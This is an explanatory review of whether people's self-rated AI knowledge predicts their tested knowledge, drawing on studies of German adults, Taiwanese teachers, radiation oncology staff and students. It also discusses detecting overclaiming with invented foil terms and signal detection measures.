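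The positive group includes a study of how well Canadian doctors recognised depression and anxiety, but the review also records that the doctors who rated themselves as more sensitive to emotions were significantly less accurate in their diagnoses. The more convincing positive results came from narrow specialities. Of 178 US doctors, those more comfortable with diagnosing smallpox did better on case descriptions and photographs. Among 414 paediatricians and gynaecologists, self-described experts in recognising child sexual abuse agreed with the expert consensus on how to interpret all seven cases, and less experienced doctors agreed on five, although the experts varied widely among themselves. By analogy, asking practitioners "can you interpret the alerts from this ward's sepsis software?" is likely to produce a more accurate answer than asking "are you ready for AI?"

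### Whether noisy measures hide a closer relation

Athanasou argues that the published correlations understate how well people know themselves, because neither the self-rating nor the test is perfectly reliable. Reliability is how consistently a measure would rank the same people if they took it again, from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (the same order every time). For example, a ten-question quiz on AI would rank a hospital's staff slightly differently next week with new questions, even if nobody's knowledge had changed.

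Athanasou is right about the direction of the error. To calculate a correlation, statisticians take the amount by which two measures vary together and divide it by the spread of each. Random error widens both spreads. But if the errors in one measure have nothing to do with the errors in the other, they do not, on average, change how much the two vary together. The divisor grows, the top of the fraction stays the same, and the correlation shrinks. The standard correction reverses this:

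corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-rating × reliability of test)

If the self-rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the test 0.7, correcting the average correlation of 0.29 for measurement error raises it to about 0.39 (0.29 divided by the square root of 0.8 × 0.7). The chance that the higher of two self-raters does better then rises from 59% to 63%. Corrections in published research are of a similar size. Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's synthesis gave both corrected and uncorrected correlations, and the average rose from 0.27 to 0.35 with correction.

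Much larger corrections are possible only if the measures are very unreliable. Athanasou's example doubles a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 by assuming that both measures have a reliability of 0.5, which he describes as low. Anyone who defends a readiness survey this way has to argue that its questions are too unreliable for most other uses.

The corrected figure is also the wrong one for most decisions, because it estimates how a perfectly reliable self-rating would relate to a perfectly reliable test, and no employer has either. An employer who uses a survey to choose people for training has to work with noisy answers, but cares about real competence rather than one day's test score. It therefore makes sense to correct only for the unreliability of the test. Dividing 0.29 by the square root of the test's reliability, 0.7, gives about 0.35.

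The correction also won't work for many opinion polls, because they ask a single question about confidence or knowledge, and nobody can estimate the reliability of a single question from one round of answers. It leaves averages unchanged too, so if staff overrate themselves by 20 marks, the correction does not remove that error.

Athanasou also blames the rating scale, because people choose among a few points while test scores vary widely. The language meta-analysis gives that explanation little support, as the number of points made no significant difference. The number of questions and the reliability of the self-assessment did make a difference, so a survey organiser who wants better self-ratings should write more and clearer questions before adding points to the scale.

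A narrow range of ability also lowers the correlation between self-ratings and test scores, even when people estimate their own scores just as accurately. Suppose that test scores across a whole hospital have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 marks, and that staff estimate their own scores with random errors whose standard deviation is 30 marks. The correlation between scores and estimates is then 15/√(15² + 30²), or about 0.45. If the radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of only 6 marks and their errors are the same size as everyone else's, the correlation among radiologists is 6/√(6² + 30²), or about 0.20.

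This may account for some of the gap between language and medicine in the table. Language learners range from beginners to nearly fluent speakers, whereas medical students have all passed demanding entrance requirements. It also means that the correlation to use depends on the decision. A ministry comparing everyone from porters to data scientists may find that self-ratings sort them fairly well. A head of radiology choosing two colleagues to supervise a new AI tool should expect the lower correlation, and no statistical correction will help, because the candidates really are that similar.

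Recruitment can narrow the range as well. If mostly enthusiasts answer a survey and they know similar amounts about AI, their test scores and self-ratings will correlate less strongly than those of the whole workforce would. The opposite can happen if a survey attracts specialists and beginners but few people in between. Anyone using a correlation from such a study should first compare the standard deviation of its test scores with that of the group they have to decide about.

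## Self-rated AI knowledge compared with test scores

In other fields, self-ratings and tested ability correlate at 0.29 on average. For AI, only a few research teams have given the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. Most found a correlation weaker than that, and some found almost none. The clearest exception is a study of radiotherapy staff, in which people who rated their AI knowledge higher scored markedly better.

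### Three studies of German-speaking adults

Much of the evidence comes from one research programme at the University of Würzburg, whose members developed the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS). Respondents to this questionnaire rate themselves from 0 to 10 on abilities such as using AI, understanding it and recognising when an application contains it.

In November 2023, Koch, Carolus and colleagues gave the questionnaire and a 30-question test to 120 adults in Germany, most of them employed (*Meta AI literacy scale*, 2024). The test covered topics such as which fields use AI, what legal problems it raises and the order of steps in training a system on labelled examples. Self-rated AI literacy correlated with test scores at 0.21. The correlation was 0.25 for the part of the questionnaire about knowing and understanding AI and 0.02 for the part about creating AI, though the researchers had expected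 both to correlate with the scores. With 120 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from about 0.03 to 0.38, so the true correlation could be negligible or somewhat stronger than in other fields.

The self-ratings were more closely related to experience than to knowledge, correlating at 0.49 with how often people said they used AI. The questionnaire's best predictor of test scores was how well people said they could regulate their emotions (0.41). Koch and colleagues suggest that this ability helps people learn about any subject.

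Markus and colleagues developed a more robust test by giving 514 German-speaking adults 107 multiple-choice questions and keeping the 51 that worked best. Scores on the test correlated at 0.04 with a ten-item short form of the MAILS questionnaire, with a confidence interval of about -0.05 to 0.13, which excludes the average correlation for other fields. The test looks sound, since its scores correlated at 0.58 with answers to 12 questions from two older tests and at 0.42 with a short quiz on practical computing. Measurement error can't explain the low correlation either, because correcting for the reliabilities of the test (0.83) and the questionnaire (0.77) only raises it from 0.04 to 0.05.

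The questionnaire's content is a better explanation. On the scoring sheet that Koch and colleagues published for the short form, only one item is about understanding AI. Two are about creating it, two are about learning and solving problems, one is about resisting persuasion, and one is about regulating emotions. A total across these items was unlikely to match a knowledge test closely.

Koch and colleagues hoped for a positive correlation and counted 0.21 as support for their questionnaire. Markus and colleagues wanted to show that their test measures something other than self-perception, so they hoped for a correlation no higher than 0.20 and counted 0.04 as support for the test. Both arguments are reasonable, but they show that an employer choosing a questionnaire learns little from the word "validated".

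The largest sample comes from a 12-question version of the test, which Markus, Carolus and Wienrich published in 2026 with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. According to Verí, its scores correlated at 0.59 with another test and at 0.05 with the short form of MAILS. The published p-value for the second correlation is 0.11, but it should be about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance if there were really none. The figures would agree if only about 1,000 people had completed both measures, or if the correlation were nearer 0.035, but the correlation is tiny in either case.

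### Verí's pooled estimate

In September 2026 Verí combined the three correlations into an average of 0.055. Each study counts roughly in proportion to its size, so the one with 2,131 people has 77% of the weight. With a correlation of 0.055, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair also has the higher test score about 52% of the time.

The width of the 95% interval depends on the method. If the three studies are assumed to measure exactly the same thing, the uncertainty is based on the total number of people, and the interval runs from 0.018 to 0.092. Verí prefers the more cautious Hartung-Knapp method, which estimates the uncertainty from how much the studies disagree. This gives a standard error of about 0.024, which is multiplied by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only three studies. The interval is then 0.055 plus or minus about 0.10, or -0.047 to 0.156.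 Even at the top of that range, the person who rated their own knowledge higher would score better than the other only 55% of the time.

The inconsistent p-value matters little. If 1,000 people had completed both measures, weighting the studies by size would give an average of about 0.06. A more serious limit is that all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of MAILS with German-speaking adults, so the estimate may describe that questionnaire better than self-ratings of AI knowledge in general. Removing the largest study also roughly doubles the average, to 0.107, and leaves an interval so wide (-0.75 to 0.83) that it rules out almost nothing.

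Verí also found other comparisons, including one in a professional population, but had not finished extracting their results. The pool contains only the figures that were ready, so 0.055 is not a settled correlation for practitioners.

### Taiwanese teachers

Zhang and colleagues studied 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, who are closer to the people readiness surveys usually include. The researchers designed the self-ratings and the test around the same framework, so that both would cover concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. Teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" from 1 to 5. The test questions described situations. For one, teachers had to identify which classroom task suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied.

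After dropping questions that worked poorly, the researchers had 13 self-rating statements in four groups and 18 test questions in three. They reported a correlation for every pairing:

| Self-rating | Test: understanding concepts | Test: judging what AI can do | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
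| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

All 12 correlations are positive, but five are below about 0.12, the minimum for statistical significance with 288 people. Measurement error lowers the observed correlations, and correcting the highest one for the unreliability of both measures raises it from 0.24 to about 0.32.

Self-ratings matched test scores on the same subject less closely than one might expect. Teachers' ratings of their own ethical awareness followed their scores on concepts (0.23) more closely than their scores on practical and ethical use (0.11), and every other self-rating also followed the concepts score most closely. It seems that teachers who understand the concepts rate themselves a little higher on everything. The ratings could therefore help a school authority see who knows more overall, but they would be of very little help in deciding whether to run a course on ethics or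 on evaluating AI's answers.

Verí averaged the 12 correlations, getting 0.146, and added the result to the pool as a separate check. This raised the overall average to 0.079, with an interval from -0.025 to 0.181. That average mixes pairings on different subjects, so it probably understates the correlation between total scores on the two measures.

Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, and it produced six:

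- 43 teachers (15%) rated themselves high and scored lower on the test, which the researchers call overestimation;
- 59 (20%) rated themselves low but scored near the average, which they call underestimation;
- 47 (16%) scored well and gave themselves average ratings;
- 40 (14%) were moderately high on both;
- 37 and 62 (34% together) formed two groups near the average on both.

All the scores are standardised, so the labels describe where a teacher stands relative to the other 287, not whether she overrates herself. The result therefore doesn't show that 15% of teachers are overconfident about AI. Any two weakly correlated measures will also yield some people who are high on one and low on the other.

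The study gives no good reason to think that AI training makes teachers' self-ratings more accurate. Among the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below. The 102 who had not studied it included no such group. The researchers conclude that prior learning is associated with fewer extreme mismatches, partly because only the untrained teachers included a group of 30 who were low on both measures. But those 30 are not evidence of a mismatch, because they judged their standing correctly.

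### Students doing tasks with a chatbot

Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect standard too. A teacher might use a chatbot well without knowing what "temperature" means, and Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge often predicts behaviour poorly. A fairer comparison would look at whether test scores or self-ratings better predict how well people do a task with AI.

*GLAT* (2024) compares how well self-ratings and test scores predict students' performance on tasks done with a chatbot. Its Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test has 20 multiple-choice questions. In one, an AI summary of a research paper contains a claim about children's screen time, and the test-taker must choose what to do next. The sensible answer is to check the paper. In the study, 83 students took the test, rated their own ChatGPT literacy and completed tasks with the help of a chatbot. The study then used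 regression to estimate how much each measure added to the prediction when the others were held constant, while also accounting for the students' earlier performance and their skill at reading charts and other visualisations.

Test scores predicted task performance, while the estimate for self-ratings was slightly negative and not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that a short test is worth giving, but the study's 83 people are too few to rule out a weak positive relation between self-ratings and performance. Verí left the study out of the pool because the published regression doesn't show how closely self-ratings and test scores were correlated.

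Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, reused 11 of those test questions in a survey of new engineering students at the University of Louisville, during the first week of classes in autumn 2025. Across the 212 responses analysed, test scores and self-ratings correlated at 0.07, which was not significant. Because the team is independent of the Würzburg programme and used a different questionnaire, this result makes it less likely that MAILS alone explains the low correlations. Adding this study to Verí's three leaves the average correlation, weighted by sample size, at about 0.056.

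Das and colleagues then compared students who reported more and less experience with generative AI. The experienced group rated themselves higher (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got fewer questions right (55% against 60%). The score gap is about half a question out of 11, which is weak evidence that the experienced students knew less. It is safer to conclude that they were more confident but no more knowledgeable.

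The test was also weak, with a reliability of only 0.53. Correcting for that and for the unreliability of the self-ratings raises 0.07 to about 0.11. Some questions of this type may even count against experienced users. One of the original 20 is about whether a language model is likely to summarise the latest market trends accurately in real time. The expected answer was presumably no, because the model's training data is out of date, but many chatbots now search the web. Zhang and colleagues also object that the test's questions on technical terms such as "token" may measure unfamiliarity with jargon more than readiness to use AI in a classroom.

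A class study in *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) found a correlation of -0.39 between students' self-rated AI knowledge and their test scores. The reported p-value of 0.21 implies a sample of only about 12 students, which is too small to show how the two are related in general.

### The exception in radiation oncology

Malone and colleagues found a much closer relation between self-ratings and test scores. Before the 22 knowledge questions, staff rated their own AI knowledge as "none", "basic", "moderate" or "advanced". Among the medical physicists, oncologists and radiation therapists who finished, 125 chose "none", 250 "basic", 83 "moderate" and 16 "advanced". Test scores rose with self-rating, and the difference between every pair of groups was significant.

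The researchers report the strength of the relation as a Kruskal-Wallis statistic, H = 107.8, which most readers will find hard to interpret. To calculate it, statisticians rank everyone by test score and compare the average rank in each group. If ratings had nothing to do with scores, the average ranks would be similar and H would be small. H can be converted into the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. With N respondents and k groups, and with an allowance for differences that arise by chance, the share is

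(H − k + 1) / (N − k)

For 474 people in four groups, that is 104.8/470, or about 22%. Its square root, 0.47, is roughly comparable to a correlation, though slightly high because the method counts any pattern of differences between groups, not only a steady rise. It is well above the 0.29 for other fields and about eight times Verí's average.

The same formula shows how the self-ratings compare with the other things the researchers asked about:

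| Characteristic | H | Groups | Respondents | Share of variation in test ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with AI terms | 111.4 | 4 | 475 | 23% |
| Self-rated AI knowledge | 107.8 | 4 | 474 | 22% |
| Profession | 93.9 | 3 | 475 | 19% |
| Training in AI | 53.8 | 4 | 474 | 11% |
| Main responsibility (such as clinical work or research) | 23.9 | 4 | 475 | 4% |
| How important they think AI is | 7.7 | 4 | 475 | 1% |
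| Career stage | 2.6 | 4 | 473 | 0% |

### Why the result might be so different

**Differences between professions.** Some of the relation between self-ratings and test scores probably comes from combining three professions with very different levels of knowledge. The median score was 73% for physicists, 55% for oncologists and 41% for radiation therapists. Physicists commission and check AI systems, and their core curricula include AI, so most of them have good reason to rate themselves above a therapist. If so, self-ratings could be good at ranking staff by knowledge across the department but poor at it within each profession.

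A rough calculation suggests that profession can't be the whole explanation. Profession accounts for 19% of the variation in test scores, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. If it were just as closely related to the self-ratings, removing its influence from both would reduce the correlation between them from 0.47 to (0.47 − 0.44²)/(1 − 0.44²), or about 0.34. That is still higher than any correlation Zhang and colleagues found before correction. Markus and colleagues also sampled many occupations, from computing to health care, and found self-ratings almost useless as a guide to test scores, but occupation accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those scores.

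The test leans heavily on technical terms such as "supervised learning", "loss function" and "foundation model". People can rate their comfort with AI terminology by recalling whether they have met such words, which is also what the test checks. This would explain why comfort with terms matched test scores slightly better than self-rated knowledge did. It also limits what the result means for patient safety. Oncologists and therapists did best on questions about data quality, bias and changes in clinical practice, which matter a good deal when staff supervise an AI tool. But most of them misread an AI prediction as a certainty instead of a probability, and comfort with vocabulary may reveal little about whether someone would make that mistake.

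The staff answered a more specific question than the MAILS respondents did. They rated only their knowledge of AI, and anyone who had never studied the subject could truthfully choose the lowest rating, "none". MAILS respondents rated a wide range of abilities without such a reference point. In the study by Koch and colleagues, though, narrowing the rating to knowledge raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.25, so the narrower question is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

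Drop-out could have raised or lowered the correlation between self-ratings and test scores. The correlation would fall if the people who left were mostly those with low ratings and little knowledge, and rise if people left when they realized during the test that they had been overconfident. The researchers' check on drop-out confirmed the order of the professions, but that doesn't show whether drop-out affected the correlation.

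The middle half of the radiation staff scored between 45.5% and 81.8%, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points if the scores are normally distributed, compared with about 15 in the Markus sample. Some of that difference comes from the tests themselves, but a wider range of knowledge among the radiation staff would raise the correlation between self-ratings and test scores.

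The combination of large differences between professions and shared vocabulary seems the most likely explanation, because the other studies mostly lack both. Nobody has tested this, but the researchers could do so with their existing data by reporting the relation within each profession and separately for the questions on terminology and on clinical data.

### Whether self-assessment can stand in for a test

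Malone and colleagues conclude that the relation between comfort and test scores "validates the use of self-assessment as a scalable proxy for workforce monitoring". They have a fair case for one purpose. A professional society that wants a quick idea of which groups of radiation staff know least could ask staff to rate their own knowledge, and the ranking of the groups would probably be right.

But a hospital could decide whom to train first almost as well from its staff list. Profession accounts for 19% of the variation in test ranks and self-rated knowledge for 22%, so giving therapists priority without a survey would use almost as much information. The survey is worth running only if the ratings help predict test ranks among people in the same profession.

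Monitoring also requires tracking change over time, but this study measured everyone only once. Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that self-ratings correlate more strongly with people's motivation than with how much they learn. If staff hear AI terms more often each year, they could become steadily more comfortable without getting better at spotting faulty outputs.

Even in this sample, self-ratings are a poor proxy for test scores when the decision is about an individual. About 78% of the variation in test ranks is among people who gave the same rating, and some people who chose "none" or "basic" scored near the top. Malone and colleagues call them a "hidden talent" pool, and a hospital that relied on self-ratings would overlook them. The ratings are also coarse. Two of these respondents picked at random have a 38% chance of having given the same rating, in which case it can't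 help you choose between them.

The staff answered anonymously and had nothing to gain by exaggerating. If a hospital used the same question to decide who may supervise an AI tool, some people would have a reason to choose "advanced". The researchers' claim is best applied only to anonymous surveys of similar staff, and other employers should test some of their own staff before relying on it.

### Comparing countries

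Self-ratings can also rank countries in the wrong order. In *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) tested 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US with an updated version of the test Koch and colleagues used. The students also rated their AI self-efficacy by responding to statements such as "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI."

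German students had the highest test scores, more than half a standard deviation above those in both other countries, but the lowest self-ratings. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, field of study, degree and parents' education. A ministry that ranked the three countries by self-ratings would therefore put the highest-scoring country last.

The researchers removed two test questions that were easier for students in some countries than for equally able students elsewhere. They describe no such check on the self-rating statements, so differences in how students from each country use rating scales could explain some of the reversal. Any international readiness survey that compares average confidence has the same problem.

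### Attitudes to AI

Self-rated and tested knowledge also seem to go with different attitudes. In a separate sample of 149 adults, almost all in the UK, Koch and colleagues found that self-rated AI literacy correlated at 0.55 with a positive attitude to AI, more than twice its correlation with test scores in their German sample. This may be partly because self-rated literacy and attitude are both questionnaire answers, and people who like AI may readily agree with favourable statements about it and about themselves.

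Tested knowledge has a weaker and less consistent relation to enthusiasm. Among the radiation staff, views on AI's importance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in test ranks. Verí describes a 2026 study by Inbal Klein-Avraham and colleagues, who tested 800 internet users in Israel. Those who knew more about judging AI-generated information and about AI's place in society trusted generative AI less. But in the three-country study, the German students had both the highest scores and the most positive attitudes.

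No study in this group reported how self-ratings, test scores and attitudes all relate to one another, so the contrast rests on comparing different samples. It is still reason to be careful with a common survey finding, that the staff who know most about AI are the keenest to adopt it. If the survey asked people to rate their own knowledge, the finding may show little more than that people who like AI also feel they understand it. A hospital that chose the staff with the highest self-ratings as its AI safety reviewers could end up with a panel that was already enthusiastic about AI.

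## Using invented items to detect overclaiming

Some people claim knowledge they cannot have, which may be one reason self-rated AI knowledge correlates so weakly with test scores. Survey organisers can look for this overclaiming without setting a full test by mixing a few invented terms, called foils, into a list of real ones and asking people how familiar each term is. Anyone who claims to know a foil is either mistaken or bluffing.

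The idea comes from consumer research. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with consumer items that did not exist. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that as many as one in five consumers in one early study had opinions on imaginary products.

### Hits and false alarms

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and his collaborators developed the modern version. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire of 150 items in ten categories, such as history, literature and physical sciences. Each category has 12 real items and 3 invented ones, called foils. People rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The physical sciences items include real terms such as nuclear fusion and plate tectonics, and the foils "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax".

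The hit rate is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils, or invented items, that they claim to know. Among 137 Canadian students, the average hit rate was 44% and the average false-alarm rate was 25%, counting any rating above 0 as a claim. Without the foils, the researchers would have had only the hit rate.

The two rates are used to calculate an accuracy score, which measures how well someone tells real items from foils, and a bias score, which measures how readily they claim to know items, real or not. The students' accuracy scores predicted their results on a short IQ test (a standardised coefficient of 0.52, which can be read much like a correlation), and their bias scores predicted narcissism (0.35).

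A list that includes invented items may measure ability better than ordinary self-ratings do. Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, report correlations of 0.46 to 0.50 between two ability tests and accuracy at telling real items from invented ones, whereas students' direct ratings of their own intelligence rarely correlate with tests above 0.25. Everyone finished the 150 items within 15 minutes. But the items covered general knowledge, and the list was much longer than most readiness surveys have room for.

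### Two clinicians and 25 AI terms

Suppose a hospital gives its clinicians a list of 20 real AI terms and 5 invented ones, and asks them to tick the ones they know. Clinician A ticks 15 real terms and 2 invented ones. Clinician B ticks 11 real terms and 1 invented one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.35 | 0.35 |
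| Accuracy (d′) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Bias (c) | −0.21 | 0.36 |
| Vocabulary-test correction | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The d′ and c scores come from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions such as whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. The theory assumes that every term gives a person some feeling of familiarity. The feelings from real terms are stronger on average than those from invented terms, but the two sets overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. People tick a term when the feeling passes their own threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is c. The formulas are

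d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is 0.67.

Clinician A ticks 40% of the invented terms, so her threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above their centre. She ticks 75% of the real terms, so it is 0.67 below the centre of those. The two centres are therefore about 0.93 apart, and the midpoint between them is 0.46 above the invented terms' centre. Her threshold is 0.21 below that midpoint, so c is −0.21. Clinician B's threshold is 0.36 above his midpoint.

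By this measure the two clinicians tell real terms from invented ones equally well, and A reports knowing four more terms only because she needs less familiarity before she ticks one. A negative c means a tendency to claim knowledge of terms. Many papers on overclaiming, including those by Paulhus and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means more claiming, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

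### Choosing a correction

The last row of the table uses a formula that Meara and Buxton devised for testing the vocabulary of language learners:

share known = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The correction assumes that people know some of the real terms and claim the rest as often as they claim invented ones. On that assumption, A knows 58% of the real terms and B knows 44%. A also ticks 40% of the 42% she doesn't know, which adds 17 points and gives the observed 75%.

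So A is 14 points ahead under one correction and level with B, or slightly behind, under the other. Neither formula is wrong, but the vocabulary formula suits someone who either knows a term or bluffs, while d′ suits someone with vague feelings of familiarity. Ticks alone can't show which description fits, but ratings from 0 to 6 can help. An analyst can count a claim as any rating above 0, then any rating above 1, and so on, which gives six pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. When plotted, these pairs should lie on a straight line if the vocabulary formula is right and on a curve if the bell-curve model behind d′ is right. Whichever correction a survey report uses, it should also give the two raw rates so that readers can apply the other.

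*Disease vocabulary size as a surrogate marker for physicians' disease knowledge volume* (Tanaka, Ueda and colleagues, 2018) applied the vocabulary formula to 102 Japanese doctors. Each doctor rated 20 fairly rare diseases, 10 common ones and 10 invented ones. The doctors claimed to know 54% of the rarer diseases and 5.5% of the invented ones, so the correction lowered the first figure only to 52%. The same formula, applied to the Canadian students' average rates, lowers 44% to about 25%.

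The doctors' study also shows that the answer options can affect the results more than the foils do. Besides "haven't heard", doctors could choose "can imagine" if a disease's name was self-explanatory. The researchers decided to count that answer as not knowing the disease, but their published totals seem to leave it out. Counting it as they intended would put the share of rarer diseases known at about 48% before correction and 45% after.

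Correcting for overclaiming lowers the figures most for terms that few people know. One team surveying awareness of the effective altruism movement included an invented term, "Globally neutral advocacy", which had no results on Google. Over 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of it. If 12% of a hospital's staff claimed to have heard of an invented AI term, the correction would lower the figure for a well-known real term from 80% to 77%, and for an obscure one from 20% to 9%. Headlines reporting that one in five clinicians has heard of a specialised technique therefore deserve more distrust than those about well-known terms.

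### People who feel like experts

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, reports five studies of overclaiming with 570 participants. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as inflation and home equity, and three were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for actual knowledge. The same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*.

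Vanity doesn't seem to be the main reason people overclaim. When the researchers warned 49 people that some terms in a list were made up, overclaiming fell in general, but those who thought themselves expert still overclaimed more than others. In another experiment, people who first took an easy geography quiz came to feel more knowledgeable about US geography. They were then more likely than people who had taken a hard quiz or none to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Feeling like an expert therefore causes some of the overclaiming. Opening a readiness survey with a few easy AI questions may raise the self-ratings that follow.

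Press coverage, including Fradera's title, tended to drop the distinction between feeling expert and being expert. Later work shows that the distinction matters. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their own studies in 2024 and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to overclaim in it, especially if they also thought of themselves as experts. They call the protection "modest". High self-ratings in a readiness survey therefore come both from people who know the subject, who overclaim a little less, and from people who only feel that they know it, who overclaim more.

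*WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable* (Malina, 2025) reports that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. This figure can't be compared directly with the 5.5% among the Japanese doctors because the two measure different things. If doctors claim to know each invented term 5.5% of the time, and their claims are independent, 43% of them will claim to know at least one out of ten. A figure for "at least one" therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of invented terms.

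Introductory training can make overclaiming worse. Atir and Dunning found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms than students in a comparison class. They found the same after a psychology and law class, and the students were still overclaiming more two years later. In two randomized experiments, short training on GPS had a similar effect. Atir and Dunning suggest that trainees feel more expert and have learned just enough to invent a plausible meaning for a term they have never seen.

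The UK's plan to train 10 million workers in AI is an obvious place to watch for this. A trainee who has learned what a chatbot's "temperature" is could easily find an invented term about temperature familiar. If a survey after the course shows rising familiarity with real AI terms, that rise should be corrected for any increase in claims about invented ones. Suppose claims about real terms go from 40% to 60% and claims about invented terms from 10% to 30%. The vocabulary formula puts real knowledge at 33% before the course and 43% after it, a gain of about 10 points instead of 20.

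### Whether foils improve prediction

Psychologists disagree about whether foils (invented items) make self-reports more useful, and most of the debate has been about job applicants. Exaggeration on a personality questionnaire is hard to detect, and foils might show which applicants are exaggerating.

In *Overclaiming as a measure of faking*, Bing, Kluemper and colleagues (2011) used overclaiming as a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction by removing error from another variable. A personality test score mixes real traits with exaggeration, so subtracting a measure of exaggeration should leave a better score. Among undergraduates, this correction improved the prediction of later academic success.

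In 2015, Feeney and Goffin found little benefit in measuring overclaiming. Their participants pretended to apply for a job in a shop, and overclaiming had almost no relation to how much they later admitted to faking. A measure based on how much their extraversion scores rose when they were applying did better.

Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, point out that both teams used lists with academic content. Claiming academic knowledge helps someone who wants a university place, as in the first study, but it does little for someone who wants to work in a shop. They argue that overclaiming reveals faking only when people want the outcome and believe that the listed knowledge will help them get it. They tested this in three ways:

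- Among 519 applicants for firefighter jobs, those who overclaimed on a list of job-relevant terms also showed more of the other signs of faking.
- In an experiment with 252 people, participants overclaimed more on a job-relevant list than on an irrelevant one when they imagined applying for a job, compared with when they answered honestly.
- In a simulated selection with 259 people, participants overclaimed more when they were competing for selection than when they were answering for research. Those who overclaimed during the selection were more likely to behave badly afterwards.

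Others have since supported this explanation. Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022), in *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit*, gave 432 people at German universities the same general-knowledge list of 30 real terms and 12 foils. Those who imagined applying to be a science journalist overclaimed most, followed by those who imagined applying to be a psychotherapist, then those who answered honestly. An earlier study by Diedenhofen and colleagues repeated Feeney and Goffin's comparison with a list that suited the job, and found overclaiming about as good as the rival measure. In both studies people were only pretending to want a job, so the firefighters are better evidence of what happens when the stakes are real.

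This literature gives little reason to treat people who overclaim in an anonymous readiness survey as dishonest. If a hospital uses invented items when choosing who supervises an AI tool, those items should resemble AI terms relevant to that role, because invented general-knowledge items would miss exaggerated claims about AI.

Researchers also disagree about what the bias score measures. Paulhus and colleagues saw it as a sign of self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself too favourably. But in an anonymous online survey of 798 students at a German university, overclaiming was almost unrelated to the scale for honestly held self-flattery (r = 0.03). It correlated at 0.26 with overconfidence about test answers, but did not group statistically with overconfidence, personality, or any of the scales meant to catch people who want to look good. The researchers took this as a point in favour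 of the overclaiming measure, since it seems to capture something that personality doesn't explain. It is also a reason not to call high scorers narcissists. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (2021) also reports no link with risk preferences, but a medium correlation with confidence.

The German students' bias scores also correlated at 0.38 with a test of knowledge. Such scores combine claims about real and invented terms, so knowing more raises them. Suppose a third clinician, C, ticks 18 of the 20 real AI terms and only 1 of the 5 foils. Her c is −0.22, almost the same as A's, although she ticked half as many invented terms as A and her d′ is 2.12. A hospital that screened out people with a low c would lose its best-informed clinician. Anyone who uses foils to judge individuals should look at accuracy first.

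Evidence is still missing on the question that matters most for readiness surveys, which is whether self-rated AI knowledge matches AI test scores more closely after a correction for foils. The closest results come from older research on applicants who claimed skills or experience that don't exist. Dunlop and colleagues cite three studies in which those applicants did worse on objective performance tests.

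### Invented terms in AI surveys

A brief search for AI surveys that include invented AI terms found none. It could easily have missed some, but the technique is clearly uncommon.

Adding foils would often be easy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how familiar they were with eight concepts, from well-known ones such as machine learning algorithms to specialised ones such as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what goals an AI should be given. Answers were on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". This is nearly the format that Paulhus and colleagues used, but all eight concepts are real. Adding two invented concepts would have made 20% of the items foils and shown how much of the claimed familiarity to believe.

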